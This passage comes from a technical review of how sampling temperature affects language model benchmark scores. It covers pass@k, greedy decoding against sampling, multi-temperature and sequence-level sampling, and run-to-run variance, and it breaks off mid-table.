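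This explanation may not hold in general. PolyCoder's best pass@100 was 17.7%, or 29 problems, so a difference of a few problems could have changed which temperature was best. Codex was much more capable and did well at T=0.8 and above. The finding is better treated as a reason to measure the best temperature for each model.

### Whether different temperatures solve different problems

If some problems need a low temperature and others a high one, testing a model at a single temperature will miss some problems it can solve. Wu and colleagues tested this with four Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. The models made 1,024 attempts at each problem at each of 12 temperatures from 0.1 to 1.2, plus one greedy attempt. The problems came from five benchmarks: AIME 2024, AIME 2025, the hardest part of MATH500, LiveCodeBench and Hi-ToM. LiveCodeBench contains recent problems from programming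 contests and websites, and Hi-ToM contains questions about what characters in a story believe about one another's beliefs.

The models solved the easy problems at every temperature, but the set of hard problems they solved varied somewhat with temperature. Counting a problem as solved if the model solved it at any temperature raised the score by an average of 7.3 points compared with 1,024 attempts at T=0.6. On LiveCodeBench the average gain was 5.7 points, and Qwen3-8B solved about 70 of 175 problems instead of 57.

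The combined score used about 12 times as many attempts as the score at T=0.6, so the extra attempts could explain the gain. To check this, Wu and colleagues ran Qwen3-4B 13,312 times on each AIME 2025 problem at T=0.7. It solved no more problems than with 1,024 attempts. Using several temperatures raised the score by 6.67 points, or two of the 30 problems.

With the extra attempts, more problems had at least one correct final answer. Wu and colleagues then used GPT-5 to compare the reasoning behind the new successes with human-written solutions, and it classified all of these successes as guesses. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would produce at least one correct answer for 64% of problems with 1,024 attempts, and for virtually all of them with 13,312.

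The GPT-5 check covered only AIME, so the other results may still include guesses. Guessing is a particular concern on Hi-ToM, where the smallest model scored 71.5% at T=0.6 and the next larger one only 37.0%. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that weaker models sometimes solve Hi-ToM problems for spurious reasons. Without Hi-ToM, the average gain falls from 7.3 points to 6.6.

Chance also makes it hard to tell which problems need a particular temperature. One AIME problem is to count the zeros of sin(7π sin(5x)) between 0 and 2π. Qwen3-4B solved it twice in 1,024 attempts at T=0.7 and never in 1,024 attempts at T=0.9. Wu and colleagues present this as a problem the model can solve at only one of the two temperatures. But if the true success rate were 2 in 1,024 at both temperatures, a batch of 1,024 attempts would contain no success about one time in seven.

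The same objection applies to the combined score. Even if temperature made no difference, 12 batches of attempts would solve slightly different sets of very hard problems, and together they would solve more than any one batch. Only a control with the same total number of attempts at one temperature can rule this out. The study has one such control, for one model on 30 problems, and the difference was two problems.

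The evidence against relying on very low temperatures is more direct. When Wu and colleagues built up the full set of solved problems one temperature at a time, they needed fewer temperatures if they started with the high ones. At higher temperatures, the model could generally still solve the problems it solved at low ones, so they left out temperatures from 0.1 to 0.3 in a version of their method that needs less computation.

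That version also stops early on easy problems. It collects one answer per temperature in each round and stops when at least 80% of the answers at each temperature agree and the majority answer is the same at every temperature. Together, the two changes cut computation by 27% to 46% on average, depending on the model, with an average loss of at most 2.6 points.

Multi-temperature sampling can also help show whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or makes existing ones more reliable. Wu and colleagues compared Qwen3-4B with Polaris-4B-Preview, a version trained further by reinforcement learning. On AIME 2025, the trained model did clearly better with few attempts. When the original model's attempts covered temperatures from 0 to 1.4, each model failed on only three problems, and both failed on two of the same ones. On this benchmark, the extra training seems mostly to have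 made the model succeed more often on problems it could already solve.

### Measured temperature profiles

A more precise test would hold the number of attempts fixed and measure how each question's success probability changes with temperature. Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (2026), in *One Temperature to Rule Them All?*, ran such a test on Qwen3-0.6B, Qwen3-8B, Mistral 7B Instruct and GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI. They used questions from LiveCodeBench, MATH500 and Hi-ToM, and typically drew 1,500 answers per question at each of 16 to 38 temperatures. The experiment took about 14,000 GPU hours.

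The result for each question is a temperature profile, the curve of its success probability against temperature. Nearly all the profiles had one of two shapes:

- If greedy decoding solves the question, the curve starts at 1 and falls as the temperature rises.
- If greedy decoding fails, the curve starts at 0, rises to a single peak and then falls.

The endpoints reflect the fixed answer at T=0 and the noise at extreme temperatures. The single peak is an empirical finding, and the evidence for it is somewhat indirect. Orly and colleagues fitted smooth curves that could have only one peak, and found that deviations from these curves were rare and mostly too small to distinguish from measurement error.

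For many questions of the second shape, the success rate peaks just above T=0. These questions are usually easy, and a little randomness is enough for the model to avoid its wrong greedy answer. A test at T=0 counts such a question as a failure, although the model would usually get it right at T=0.1.

Orly and colleagues define a question's hardness as

H = −1 / ln(1 − P)

where P is its success probability at the best temperature and ln is the natural logarithm. H is the number of attempts needed for about a 63% chance of at least one success. A question that the model solves in 1% of attempts has a hardness of about 100, and one that it solves in 0.1% has a hardness of about 1,000.

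On LiveCodeBench, harder questions had somewhat higher best temperatures, excluding questions whose best temperature was very close to 0. Harder questions also had a narrower range of temperatures that worked well. Orly and colleagues call a temperature efficient for a question if it gives at least half the question's best success probability. On MATH500, a single temperature was efficient for all of the easiest questions. In the hardest groups, the largest share of questions for which a single temperature was efficient fell to a low of between one third and two thirds, depending on the model. This supports the claim by Wu and colleagues that hard problems need different temperatures from one another, although the efficient ranges shrank only slowly as questions got harder.

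The best temperatures on Hi-ToM were much higher, reaching 3 for Qwen3-8B with many attempts. Guessing probably explains part of this. Each question lists 15 options, and the grader takes the first option the model mentions as its answer. A model choosing at random would have a two-thirds chance of answering correctly at least once in 16 attempts. The analysis also left out the easier questions, on which knowing the answer would beat guessing.

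### Why a mixture of temperatures adds little

Orly and colleagues used the profiles to find the best way to divide K attempts among several temperatures. If Kⱼ attempts use temperature j, and the question's success probability at that temperature is Pⱼ, the chance that every attempt fails is the product of (1 − Pⱼ)^Kⱼ over all temperatures. The best allocation minimizes the average of this product over all questions. If the Kⱼ may be fractions, standard methods find the exact minimum, and a search of nearby whole numbers then gives a usable allocation.

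The optimal allocation solved about 10% more questions than any one fixed temperature for at least some values of K. But most of this advantage disappeared when the single temperature could change with K. On LiveCodeBench, the optimal allocation never beat the best single temperature for the same K by more than 0.5 percentage points. When the researchers tested the chosen allocation and single temperature on held-out questions, their scores differed by at most about one point in either direction.

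One reason is that dividing the attempts between temperatures leaves fewer at each question's best temperature. Suppose there are two questions and 100 attempts for each. Each question has a 2% success probability at its own best temperature and almost none at the other's. Giving 50 attempts to each temperature solves each question with probability 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or 64%. If a temperature between the two gives both questions a success probability of 1.5%, using it for all 100 attempts solves each with probability 78%. If it gives them only 0.5%, that probability falls to 39%, and dividing the attempts is better. When success is rare, a compromise temperature is better than dividing the attempts if it keeps more than about half of the best success probability, which is why the researchers define the efficient range as they do.

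The other reason is that, for a given number of attempts, temperature matters only for some questions. With 100 attempts, a model will almost certainly solve a question whether its success probability per attempt is 50% or 25%. If the probability is 0.001%, the question will almost certainly stay unsolved even if a better temperature doubles it. But raising the probability from 1% to 2% raises the chance of success within 100 attempts from 63% to 87%. The best temperature therefore depends mostly on questions with a hardness near K, and these tend to have overlapping efficient ranges.

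This also makes the choice of temperature fairly robust. Orly and colleagues divided the benchmarks by features such as subject and difficulty, and tested each part at the temperature that was best for the whole benchmark. This solved at least 10% fewer questions than the best temperature for that part in only 15 of 2,688 comparisons, all of which involved four attempts or fewer.

These results explain much of the 7.3-point gain that Wu and colleagues found. Their mixture had a larger budget, and they compared it with T=0.6, which isn't always the best temperature for many attempts. In the LiveCodeBench data of Orly and colleagues, T=0.6 was 1 to 6 points worse than the best single temperature at 512 attempts. For Mistral, dividing the attempts evenly among temperatures solved 83.3% of questions, the same as T=0.6, while the best single temperature solved 89.1% with the same budget. Even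 division was at a disadvantage in this comparison because it included temperatures up to 2, where the model solved almost nothing.

The two studies may still disagree about the hardest problems. Orly and colleagues left out every question with a best success probability below 0.1%, because they couldn't estimate its profile reliably. They also argue that such questions hardly matter with up to 1,024 attempts, but a question with a success probability of 0.09% would be solved within that many attempts 60% of the time. If the hardest questions differ most in the temperatures they need, leaving them out makes a single temperature look better than it is. Neither study tested a leading model, so the size of the effect in leading models is unknown.

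Someone who doesn't know the best temperature can still benefit from sampling at a mixture of temperatures, because some of the attempts will use a suitable one. Tuning a single temperature requires a set of similar questions with known answers.

### Changing the temperature within a program

Temperature can also vary from token to token. In most lines of code, grammar and context leave little choice about the next token, but the start of a new block involves a decision, such as whether to begin a loop or return a result. *Hot or Cold?* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2023) found that the first token of a block was usually among the hardest in a program for a model to predict. Its method, AdapT, uses a higher temperature for that token and a lower one everywhere else.

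With 15 attempts per problem, AdapT raised the HumanEval score of the 13-billion-parameter model CodeGeeX from 36.0% at the best fixed temperature to 40.9%. The gain on MBPP, a set of simple Python problems, was only 0.4 points. The smaller CodeGen model scored 43.9% on HumanEval with both AdapT and a fixed temperature of 0.8. AdapT has two temperatures to tune, and Zhu and colleagues compared it with only four fixed temperatures in their main tests, so its advantage over a carefully tuned single temperature may be smaller.

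### How much a low temperature understates pass@k

The measurements by Orly and colleagues show how much pass@k on LiveCodeBench depends on temperature:

| Model | One attempt, T=0.1 | One attempt, T=1 | 512 attempts, T=0.1 | 512 attempts, T=1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 1.1% | 3.6% | 31.2% | 77.9% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 17.8% | 14.3% | 37.3% | 89.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 58.5% | 57.3% | 75.4% | 95.5% |
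| GPT-OSS 20B | 34.4% | 40.2% | 81.4% | 96.7% |

The percentages for each model leave out the questions that it almost never solved at any temperature, so they are higher than ordinary benchmark scores and can't be used to rank the models. The percentages within each row can be compared because they cover the same questions. A pass@k figure measured at a low temperature understates how often these models can succeed within k attempts.

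The shortfall can appear with as few as four attempts, where Mistral solved 21.9% of the questions at T=0.1 and 30.8% at T=0.7. Testing with only one attempt can miss it. Qwen3-8B scored almost the same at T=1 as at the lower temperature with one attempt, but 20 points higher at T=1 with 512.

A temperature that is too high also understates pass@k. At T=1.5, Qwen3-0.6B solved only 21.5% of its questions within 512 attempts, fewer than at T=0.1. The rule from Codex that one attempt needs a low temperature and many attempts need a high one doesn't always hold. In the published results, the best temperature for Qwen3-0.6B on LiveCodeBench was 0.7 for any number of attempts, and for GPT-OSS 20B it stayed between 0.8 and 0.9. Apart from sampling error, pass@k at any one temperature is therefore a lower bound on the model's pass@k at its best temperature.

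Using the same low temperature for every model doesn't make a pass@k comparison fair, because low temperature reduces some models' scores more than others'. GPT-OSS 20B and Mistral both attempted 975 LiveCodeBench questions. Their percentages imply that, within 512 attempts per question at T=0.1, GPT-OSS solved about 624 and Mistral about 134, a ratio of 4.7 to 1. At T=1 they solved about 741 and 320, a ratio of 2.3 to 1.

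## Accuracy on a single attempt: greedy decoding against sampling

Most benchmarks give a model one attempt at each question, and most people use the first answer they get. For ordinary instruction-tuned models, a low temperature usually gives the best chance of a correct answer on a single attempt, especially in code, even if it misses many solutions over hundreds of attempts. The evidence is more mixed for reasoning models, partly because greedy decoding can get stuck in a loop and never reach an answer.

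### Ordinary models usually do better greedily

In *The Good, The Bad, and The Greedy*, Song, Wang and colleagues (2024) compared greedy decoding with sampling on seven benchmarks. They tested GPT-4-Turbo and six open models with 6 to 34 billion parameters. Each model answered every item once with greedy decoding and between 16 and 128 times with sampling. The sampled score is the average over the sampled answers, so it estimates pass@1 under sampling.

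The table shows how many models did better with greedy decoding than with sampling, and the average lead of greedy decoding. A negative lead means that sampling did better on average.

| Benchmark | Task | Better greedily | Average greedy lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | Short Python programs | 7 of 7 models | 15.8 |
| WildBench | Hard requests from real users | 3 of 3 | 4.6 |
| Arena-Hard | Technical problems | 6 of 7 | 3.9 |
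| GSM8K | School mathematics | 7 of 7 | 3.8 |
| MMLU-Redux | Multiple-choice questions | 6 of 7 | 0.9 |
| MixEval | Questions with short answers | 5 of 7 | 0.7 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | General requests | 1 of 7 | −0.4 |

(The paper gives two greedy scores for Qwen2-7B on MMLU-Redux, 64.4% and 61.0%. The table uses the first. With the second, sampling would win narrowly for that model.)

On HumanEval, sampling lowered some models' scores much more than others'. Llama-3-8B solved 58.5% of the problems greedily and only 31.8% by sampling, so its samples must have failed at least 46% of the time on the problems it solved greedily. GPT-4-Turbo fell only from 89.6% to 84.1%. Song and colleagues show an extreme case from GSM8K, in which Qwen2-7B's greedy answer was correct but 89% of its 128 sampled answers were wrong.

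Code and mathematics probably lose the most accuracy under sampling because their long solutions offer many more chances than short answers do for the kind of wrong token that Troshin and colleagues studied. In the Qwen2 family, larger models also lost less. With sampling, the 0.5-billion-parameter model kept 39% of its greedy HumanEval score, the 1.5-billion model kept 55% and the 7-billion model kept 71%. The three Yi-1.5 models show no steady trend with size.

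AlpacaEval is a weak exception. Sampling led by one point or less for five of the seven models, while Llama-3-8B gained 2.4 points from it and Mistral-7B lost 2.4. Song and colleagues suggest that the kind of request matters, since half of AlpacaEval's items are requests for information, while more than half of Arena-Hard's involve code. WildBench's category scores partly support this. Sampling left Llama-3-8B's score on creative tasks almost unchanged but cut its coding score from 24.1 to 16.0. But Qwen2-7B lost about 8 points even on creative tasks.

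The decoding method can also change which model scores higher. On Arena-Hard, Qwen2-7B beat Llama-3-8B by 23.7 to 23.5 under greedy decoding but lost by 16.1 to 18.4 under sampling.

### The gap depends on the sampling temperature

Song and colleagues used a single temperature and top-p setting for their main results, so their comparison with greedy decoding doesn't show how well sampling would have done at a lower temperature. The Codex results in the previous section suggest that the difference could be large, since greedy decoding beat sampling by only 3 points at T=0.2 but by 30 at T=1.

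Song and colleagues found that at T=1.5, models did poorly on GSM8K and HumanEval but still did fairly well on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard. This fits the idea that open-ended requests have many acceptable next words.

A moderate temperature combined with truncation can remove most of the gap. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested three base models on MATH500 at T=0.6 and top-p 0.95. Each model's average sampled score was within 1.4 points of its greedy score, and one model did better with sampling.

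Training can narrow the gap too. In *Entropy Regularization*, Dhanakshirur, Ousherovitch and Tewari (2026) fine-tuned small Qwen2.5 models on worked solutions with a penalty on entropy, which pushes a model to concentrate its probability on fewer tokens. They compared greedy decoding with sampling at T=0.8 without truncation. The table gives accuracy without the penalty and with the strongest penalty tested on each benchmark.

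| Benchmark and model | No penalty, greedy | No penalty, sampled | Strongest penalty, greedy | Strongest penalty, sampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, 1.5 billion parameters | 49.1% | 38.3% | 58.2% | 57.3% |
| MBPP, 1.5 billion | 52.7% | 42.2% | 53.8% | 51.5% |
| MATH, 7 billion | 42.0% | 37.0% | 46.7% | 46.8% |

Without the penalty, greedy decoding beat sampling at T=0.8 by 5 to 11 points, so the advantage Song and colleagues saw in 2024 persists in small models fine-tuned in the usual way. With the strongest penalty, the lead nearly disappeared, because training had concentrated the model's probabilities and sampling at T=0.8 then behaved much like sampling at a lower temperature.

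On GSM8K, the penalty added 9 points to the greedy score and 19 to the sampled one. Dhanakshirur and colleagues argue that the sampled score is closer to what their method is meant to improve, because it reflects how much probability the model gives to all its wrong answers, while the greedy score depends on only one path. But they acknowledge that part of the larger gain could come from the lower effective temperature, which doesn't affect greedy decoding. They reported greedy scores in the main paper partly for this reason and partly because those scores were higher.

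### Tasks where temperature makes little difference

The clearest null result in the older literature comes from multiple-choice questions. In *The Effect of Sampling Temperature on Problem Solving in Large Language Models*, Renze and Guven (2024) tested nine models with five prompting methods at temperatures from 0 to 1.6. Salah and Muneer (2026), in *Temperature-Dependent Performance of Prompting Strategies in Extended Reasoning Large Language Models*, report that the study found no statistically significant difference in accuracy between temperatures 0 and 1. Song and colleagues saw the same pattern on MMLU-Redux.

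In a multiple-choice test, many different explanations can lead to the same letter, so a change in wording often leaves the result unchanged. Renze and Guven's finding is therefore weak evidence about programs or long calculations. Salah and Muneer point out that averaging over prompting methods could also have obscured any effects that depend on the prompt.

A recent test of factual recall gave a similar result with newer models. For *Blind Men and the Elephant*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,094 questions about obscure facts on which published sources disagree, such as whether Mother Teresa was born on August 26 or August 27, 1910. A model recalls a fact completely if it gives all the documented answers and no wrong ones. Four open models, including GPT-OSS-120B and Gemma-4-31B, answered every question at T=0 and again at T=1, with other settings unchanged.

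The rate of complete recall differed by at most 0.46 percentage points, or five questions, between T=0 and T=1. GPT-OSS-120B, for example, scored 22.5% at T=0 and 22.7% at T=1. Pan and colleagues also compared the two runs question by question. For each model, they found no significant difference between the number of questions on which it succeeded only at T=0 and the number on which it succeeded only at T=1.

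Looping didn't noticeably hurt these models at T=0. Unfinished answers counted as failed recall, and three of the four models failed slightly less often at T=0 than at T=1. Looping may have done little harm because recalling a date takes much less reasoning than solving a contest problem.

Other recent work still favours temperature 0. In *The Communication Bottleneck*, Suau, Ferrando and colleagues (2026) had one model turn an arithmetic expression into a word problem and another recover the expression from the words. They tested 16 models with long reasoning switched off and report that T=0 gave the best accuracy. Small errors can make the answer wrong in this task, since a word problem that misplaces one bracket describes a different expression. The finding may not apply to all 16 models, because they included GPT-5, whose family rejects or ignores the temperature setting.

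### How a sampled answer can beat the greedy one

For a single attempt, sampling gains on items that greedy decoding fails and loses on items that it solves. Let g be the greedy score, a the average chance that a sample is right on the items greedy decoding fails, and b the average chance that a sample is wrong on the items it solves. Then

sampled pass@1 = g(1 − b) + (1 − g)a

and sampling does better when (1 − g)a is greater than gb.

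Sampling can beat greedy decoding more easily on hard benchmarks, where greedy decoding leaves more items unsolved. Suppose samples are wrong on 10% of attempts at the items greedy decoding solves. If the greedy score is 80%, sampling loses 8 points on those items and must succeed on more than 40% of attempts at the other items to score higher overall. If the greedy score is 20%, sampling loses only 2 points, and a success rate above 2.5% on the other items is enough.

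Reasoning models may also have a lower b and a higher a than ordinary models. A model that checks its work can sometimes recover from a badly chosen token, which lowers b. If its greedy answer fails because of a loop, slightly more random sampling may break the loop, which raises a.

### Reasoning models and repetition

In *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek-AI (2025) stopped using greedy decoding for its reasoning model's benchmark scores because long greedy answers were often repetitive and the scores were unstable. It instead sampled several answers to each question at a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.95, and reported their average accuracy as pass@1.

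Sampling also matches how DeepSeek trained its models. R1-Zero, an earlier version trained to reason through reinforcement learning alone, generated 16 answers to each training question at T=1 and was rewarded for correct ones. This training directly raises the success rate of sampled answers and improves the greedy answer only indirectly. R1-Zero's average pass@1 on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, and majority voting raised its accuracy to 86.7%. In the last stage of R1's training, however, DeepSeek lowered the temperature to 0.7 because higher values made the text incoherent.

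Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compare greedy decoding with sampling directly in *A State-Transition Framework for Efficient LLM Reasoning*. The paper mainly presents a way to make long reasoning more efficient by compressing earlier steps into a fixed-size memory. As a check, they ran their models both greedily and with DeepSeek's sampling settings, using 32 sampled runs.

The table shows results for the paper's uncompressed baseline, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and trained further on mathematics. It lists repetition as a share of all answers, converted from the paper's figures, which are shares of wrong answers.

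| Benchmark | Accuracy, greedy | Accuracy, sampled | Lost to repetition, greedy | Lost to repetition, sampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 78.8% | 80.3% | 7% | 4% |
| AMC 2023 | 62.5% | 63.6% | 15% | 10% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 22.5% | 40% | 20% |

Sampling improved accuracy on all three benchmarks. It also improved the accuracy of the version with compressed memory, by 1.9 to 2.4 points. But accuracy rose much less than repetition fell. On AIME 2024, sampling halved the share of answers lost to repetition, from 40% to 20%, yet accuracy rose by only 2.5 points. Either most of the answers that no longer got stuck repeating were still wrong, or sampling made nearly as many answers wrong as it corrected. This agrees with the earlier finding by Pipis and colleagues that a higher temperature helps a model leave a loop without making it better at choosing the right next step.

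The individual gains are small. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so a gain of 2.5 points is less than one problem. Agreement across benchmarks and models is more convincing than any one figure, but the models all come from the same small family. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues kept greedy decoding for their main results, saying that this made them easier to reproduce and avoided overstating performance.

The larger LiveCodeBench measurements by Orly and colleagues, given in the previous section, provide firmer support, but only for one model. The reasoning model GPT-OSS 20B was about 6 points more accurate per attempt at T=1 than at T=0.1, while Mistral 7B, a non-reasoning model, was less accurate at the higher temperature.

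### Grok-4.1 on olympiad problems

Salah and Muneer tested whether the best temperature for a reasoning model depends on the prompt. They used Grok-4.1, an xAI model whose extended reasoning users can switch on or off. It answered 39 problems from AMO-Bench, a set of original problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad. One prompt gave only the problem and the answer format, while the other also told the model to solve the problem step by step. With reasoning on, the model solved the following number of problems.

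| Temperature | Plain prompt | Step-by-step prompt | Both prompts together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21 of 39 | 21 of 39 | 42 of 78 |
| 0.4 | 23 of 39 | 21 of 39 | 44 of 78 |
| 0.7 | 23 of 39 | 20 of 39 | 43 of 78 |
| 1 | 20 of 39 | 23 of 39 | 43 of 78 |

Salah and Muneer recommend the plain prompt at T=0.4 to 0.7, where it solved two more problems than at T=0. But they collected only one answer per problem at each setting, so a difference of two or three problems could easily come from chance. The automatic grader's errors affected the results more than temperature did. Checking its marks by hand raised overall accuracy, which includes the runs without reasoning, by 7 to 10 percentage points, while the largest difference between two temperatures was 2.6 points.

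They also report that extended reasoning helps more at high temperatures, multiplying the score by 6 at T=0 and by 14.3 at T=1. The multiplier grew almost entirely because correct answers without reasoning fell from 7 of 78 to 3 of 78. With reasoning, there were 42 correct answers at T=0 and 43 at T=1. The safest conclusion is that Grok-4.1 with reasoning did about equally well across the whole temperature range.

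### Sampling probable answers instead of probable tokens

All these comparisons are between methods that pick one token at a time. A model might do better on a single attempt if it favoured whole answers to which it assigns high probability. Karan and Du's sampler, introduced in the first section, aims to do this by repeatedly rewriting parts of an answer. It gives the strongest reason to think that a low token-level temperature hides single-answer ability, because it needs no further training or verifier and returns one answer.

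The sampler aims at sequence-level sharpening, in which an answer x has a probability proportional to p(x)^α, where p(x) is the model's probability for the whole answer and α is 1 divided by the temperature. Karan and Du avoid the impractical sum over all possible answers with the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a method from statistical physics that only needs to compare two answers at a time. If the current answer is x and the proposed rewrite is x′, the sampler accepts the rewrite with probability

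min(1, [p(x′)^α · q(x | x′)] / [p(x)^α · q(x′ | x)])

where q(x′ | x) is the chance of proposing x′ when the current answer is x. The sum over all answers would appear in both the numerator and the denominator, so it cancels. The q terms correct for the fact that some rewrites come up more often than others.

If the model writes its proposals by ordinary sampling at T=1, the expression simplifies to

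min(1, [p(x′) / p(x)]^(α − 1))

With α=4, the sampler always accepts a rewrite that is more probable than the current answer, and it accepts a rewrite that is half as probable with probability 1/8.

In the two-token example from the first section, the most probable answer has probability 0.36 and starts with B, while ten others have probability 0.06 each and start with A. Suppose α=2 and the sampler rewrites the whole answer at each step. From an answer starting with A, it proposes the most probable answer 36% of the time and always accepts it. From the most probable answer, it proposes an answer starting with A 60% of the time but accepts only one in six of these proposals. Over many steps, it is at the most probable answer 78% of the time, which is the share that sequence-level sharpening requires.

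The number of steps needed to reach the right distribution can grow exponentially with the length of the answer. Karan and Du reduce the problem by sharpening the answer block by block. With their usual settings of α=4, 16 blocks and ten proposed rewrites per block, the model proposes 160 rewrites for one answer.

In the results from the first section, the sampler beat low-temperature sampling by 5.8 points on MATH500 and by 14.7 points on HumanEval with a different model. Karan and Du also compared it with GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method that samples several answers to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. They report that their sampler nearly matched GRPO on MATH500, which resembles GRPO's training problems, and beat it on HumanEval and AlpacaEval, which don't. Its answers also varied more, so it did better than GRPO when each was allowed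 several attempts. They conclude that base models are much better at single-attempt reasoning than they appear to be with the usual sampling methods.

### A test on harder problems

Zhang, Lu and colleagues ran the same sampler on newer base models, with answers of up to 8,192 tokens. They also trained each model with GRPO. The table shows the accuracy of a single attempt, with the GRPO-trained models in the last column.

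| Benchmark | Base model | Greedy | T=0.6 | Karan and Du's sampler | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | Qwen3-4B | 71.8% | 71.1% | 73.5% | 84.4% |
| MATH500 | Qwen3-8B | 74.6% | 76.0% | 78.5% | 89.3% |
| MATH500 | Llama-3.2-3B | 46.8% | 46.2% | 49.7% | 59.3% |
| AIME 2024 | Qwen3-4B | 16.7% | 10.0% | 9.6% | 23.1% |
| AIME 2024 | Qwen3-8B | 20.0% | 20.0% | 16.7% | 26.7% |
| AIME 2025 | Qwen3-4B | 13.3% | 9.6% | 13.8% | 22.9% |
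| AIME 2025 | Qwen3-8B | 23.3% | 20.8% | 20.4% | 26.3% |

On MATH500 the sampler beat greedy decoding by 1.7 to 3.9 points, far less than the gain from reinforcement learning. These models therefore have some single-answer ability that token-level decoding misses. On AIME the sampler gave no consistent improvement over either alternative. Some of the differences there amount to only one or two problems, but greedy decoding was at least as good as T=0.6 in all four rows.

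Longer responses seem to be part of the difficulty. On AIME, 13.1% of the sampler's responses ended in repetition and 22.4% had no final answer, compared with 6.7% and 12.2% under ordinary sampling. A sampler that favors probable text will sometimes produce loops, because loops are highly probable once they start.

The improvement on MATH500 also came mostly from Qwen3-4B being right more often on problems that it could already solve some of the time. Over eight runs per problem, the model solved 400 of the 500 problems at least once with the sampler and 408 with ordinary sampling. It solved two problems only with the sampler and ten only with ordinary sampling.

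Later work tries to make the rewriting more efficient. *Sample Where You Struggle* (2026) makes most of its rewrites where the model is uncertain about the next token. Zhang, Lu and colleagues allowed rewrites only at points that a trained predictor picked out as important. On 120 AIME problems, their method solved 9.8% per attempt, compared with 10.0% for ordinary sampling, and 24.2% within 16 attempts, compared with 30.0%.

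A much simpler change, forcing only the first word of the base model's answers, worked better. The GRPO-trained Qwen3-4B nearly always began with "Alright", and when the base model was made to do the same, its accuracy on the same 120 problems rose from 10.0% to 13.2%. The way the base model usually began its answers therefore hid some of its ability, which a different prompt could reveal at the same temperature.

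A further experiment compared the base model's most probable token with the trained model's at every step. It used the trained model's choice where the two differed, at about 4% of positions, and otherwise sampled from the base model. This raised accuracy to 18.4%, close to the trained model's 19.3%. Using the base model's most probable token where the two differed, after the same opening word, gave only 14.7%.

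This qualifies Karan and Du's conclusion. The base model could write most of a correct solution, but at a few important points its most probable token was wrong. Lowering the temperature would make those wrong tokens even more likely, and raising it would add errors elsewhere. Choosing correctly at those points required information from the trained model, so not all of the gain can count as ability the base model already had.

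### Results by type of model and task

None of these comparisons covers the leading models of late 2026, several of which don't accept a temperature setting. For the models tested, the best choice for a single attempt was as follows.

| Type of model | Task | Better for one attempt | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-tuned | Code | Greedy, by a wide margin if the sampling temperature is high | Song and colleagues; Döderlein and colleagues |
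| Instruction-tuned | Mathematics | Greedy, usually by a few points | Song and colleagues; Dhanakshirur and colleagues |
| Instruction-tuned | Multiple choice and short answers | Little difference up to T=1 | Song and colleagues; Renze and Guven |
| Instruction-tuned | Open-ended requests | Depends on the request | Song and colleagues |
| Base | Competition mathematics | Little difference on MATH500; greedy equal or ahead on AIME | Zhang, Lu and colleagues |
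| Small distilled reasoning model | Competition mathematics | Sampling at T=0.6, by 1 to 3 points | Zhang, Zhao and colleagues |
| GPT-OSS 20B, a reasoning model | Code | T=1, by about 6 points over T=0.1 | Orly and colleagues |
| Grok-4.1 with reasoning | Olympiad mathematics | No clear difference from 0 to 1 | Salah and Muneer |
| Four open models from 2025 and 2026 | Recall of obscure facts | No clear difference between 0 and 1 | Pan and colleagues |

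## Run-to-run variance and what lowering the temperature does to it

When a model's answers are sampled, its score on the same benchmark usually changes from run to run. On a small benchmark, the change can be larger than the gap between two models. Lowering the temperature to zero (greedy decoding) should give the same score on every run. But the score also depends on which questions the benchmark contains, and a lower temperature can strengthen that dependence.

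### Variance between questions and between answers

Suppose evaluators draw n items at random from a large pool of similar questions, and the model gives K independent answers to each. If p stands for an item's success probability, the variance of the average score is

Var(score) = Var(p) / n + E[p(1 − p)] / (nK)

The first term is the variance between questions. Var(p) measures how much the success probability p differs from question to question, so it reflects the chance of drawing an unusually easy or hard set. The second term is the variance between answers to the same question. A single right-or-wrong answer has variance p(1 − p), and E averages this over questions. Adding questions shrinks both terms, but adding answers per question shrinks only the second.

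A rerun uses the same items, so run-to-run variance comes from the second term alone. If a model solves each of 30 items, the number in one year's AIME, with probability 0.5, each answer has a variance of 0.25 and the score of one run has a variance of 0.25/30, or about 0.0083. The standard deviation is the square root of this, 0.091, or 9.1 percentage points. Averaging 64 runs divides the standard deviation by 8, to 1.1 points. If two such models truly differed by 3 points, each would need about 75 runs before the gap was twice the standard deviation of the measured difference.

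The average score alone doesn't determine the noise. These three models all average 50% on 30 items:

| Success probabilities | Standard deviation, one run | Mean of 10 runs | Mean of 64 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 on every item | 9.1 points | 2.9 | 1.1 |
| 0.95 on half, 0.05 on half | 4.0 points | 1.3 | 0.5 |
| 1 on half, 0 on half | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The figure of 9.1 points is a ceiling for 30 independently answered items, because p(1 − p) is largest at 0.5.

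Zhang, Cai and Chen (2025), in *Beyond the Singular*, model a benchmark this way. Each item has a success probability p drawn from an unknown distribution, and each answer to it is correct with probability p. They write the average variance of an answer as μ − μ² − Var(p), where μ is the average success probability. With one answer per item, the two terms of the formula therefore add up to μ(1 − μ)/n. A change of temperature that leaves μ the same can move variance from one term to the other, but it can't reduce the total for a single run.

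### How much scores move in practice

In their 2024 comparison of greedy decoding and sampling, Song and colleagues also recorded how much each sampled score varied between runs at T=1. The table gives the range of this variation across their seven main models, next to the highest standard deviation that independent answers could produce.

| Benchmark | Items | Standard deviation, in points | Ceiling for independent answers |
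|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 164 | 2.5 to 4.9 | 3.9 |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 0.6 to 2.5 | 1.4 |
| MMLU-Redux | 3,000 | 0.3 to 0.7 | 0.9 |
| MixEval | 4,000 | 0.2 to 0.5 | 0.8 |

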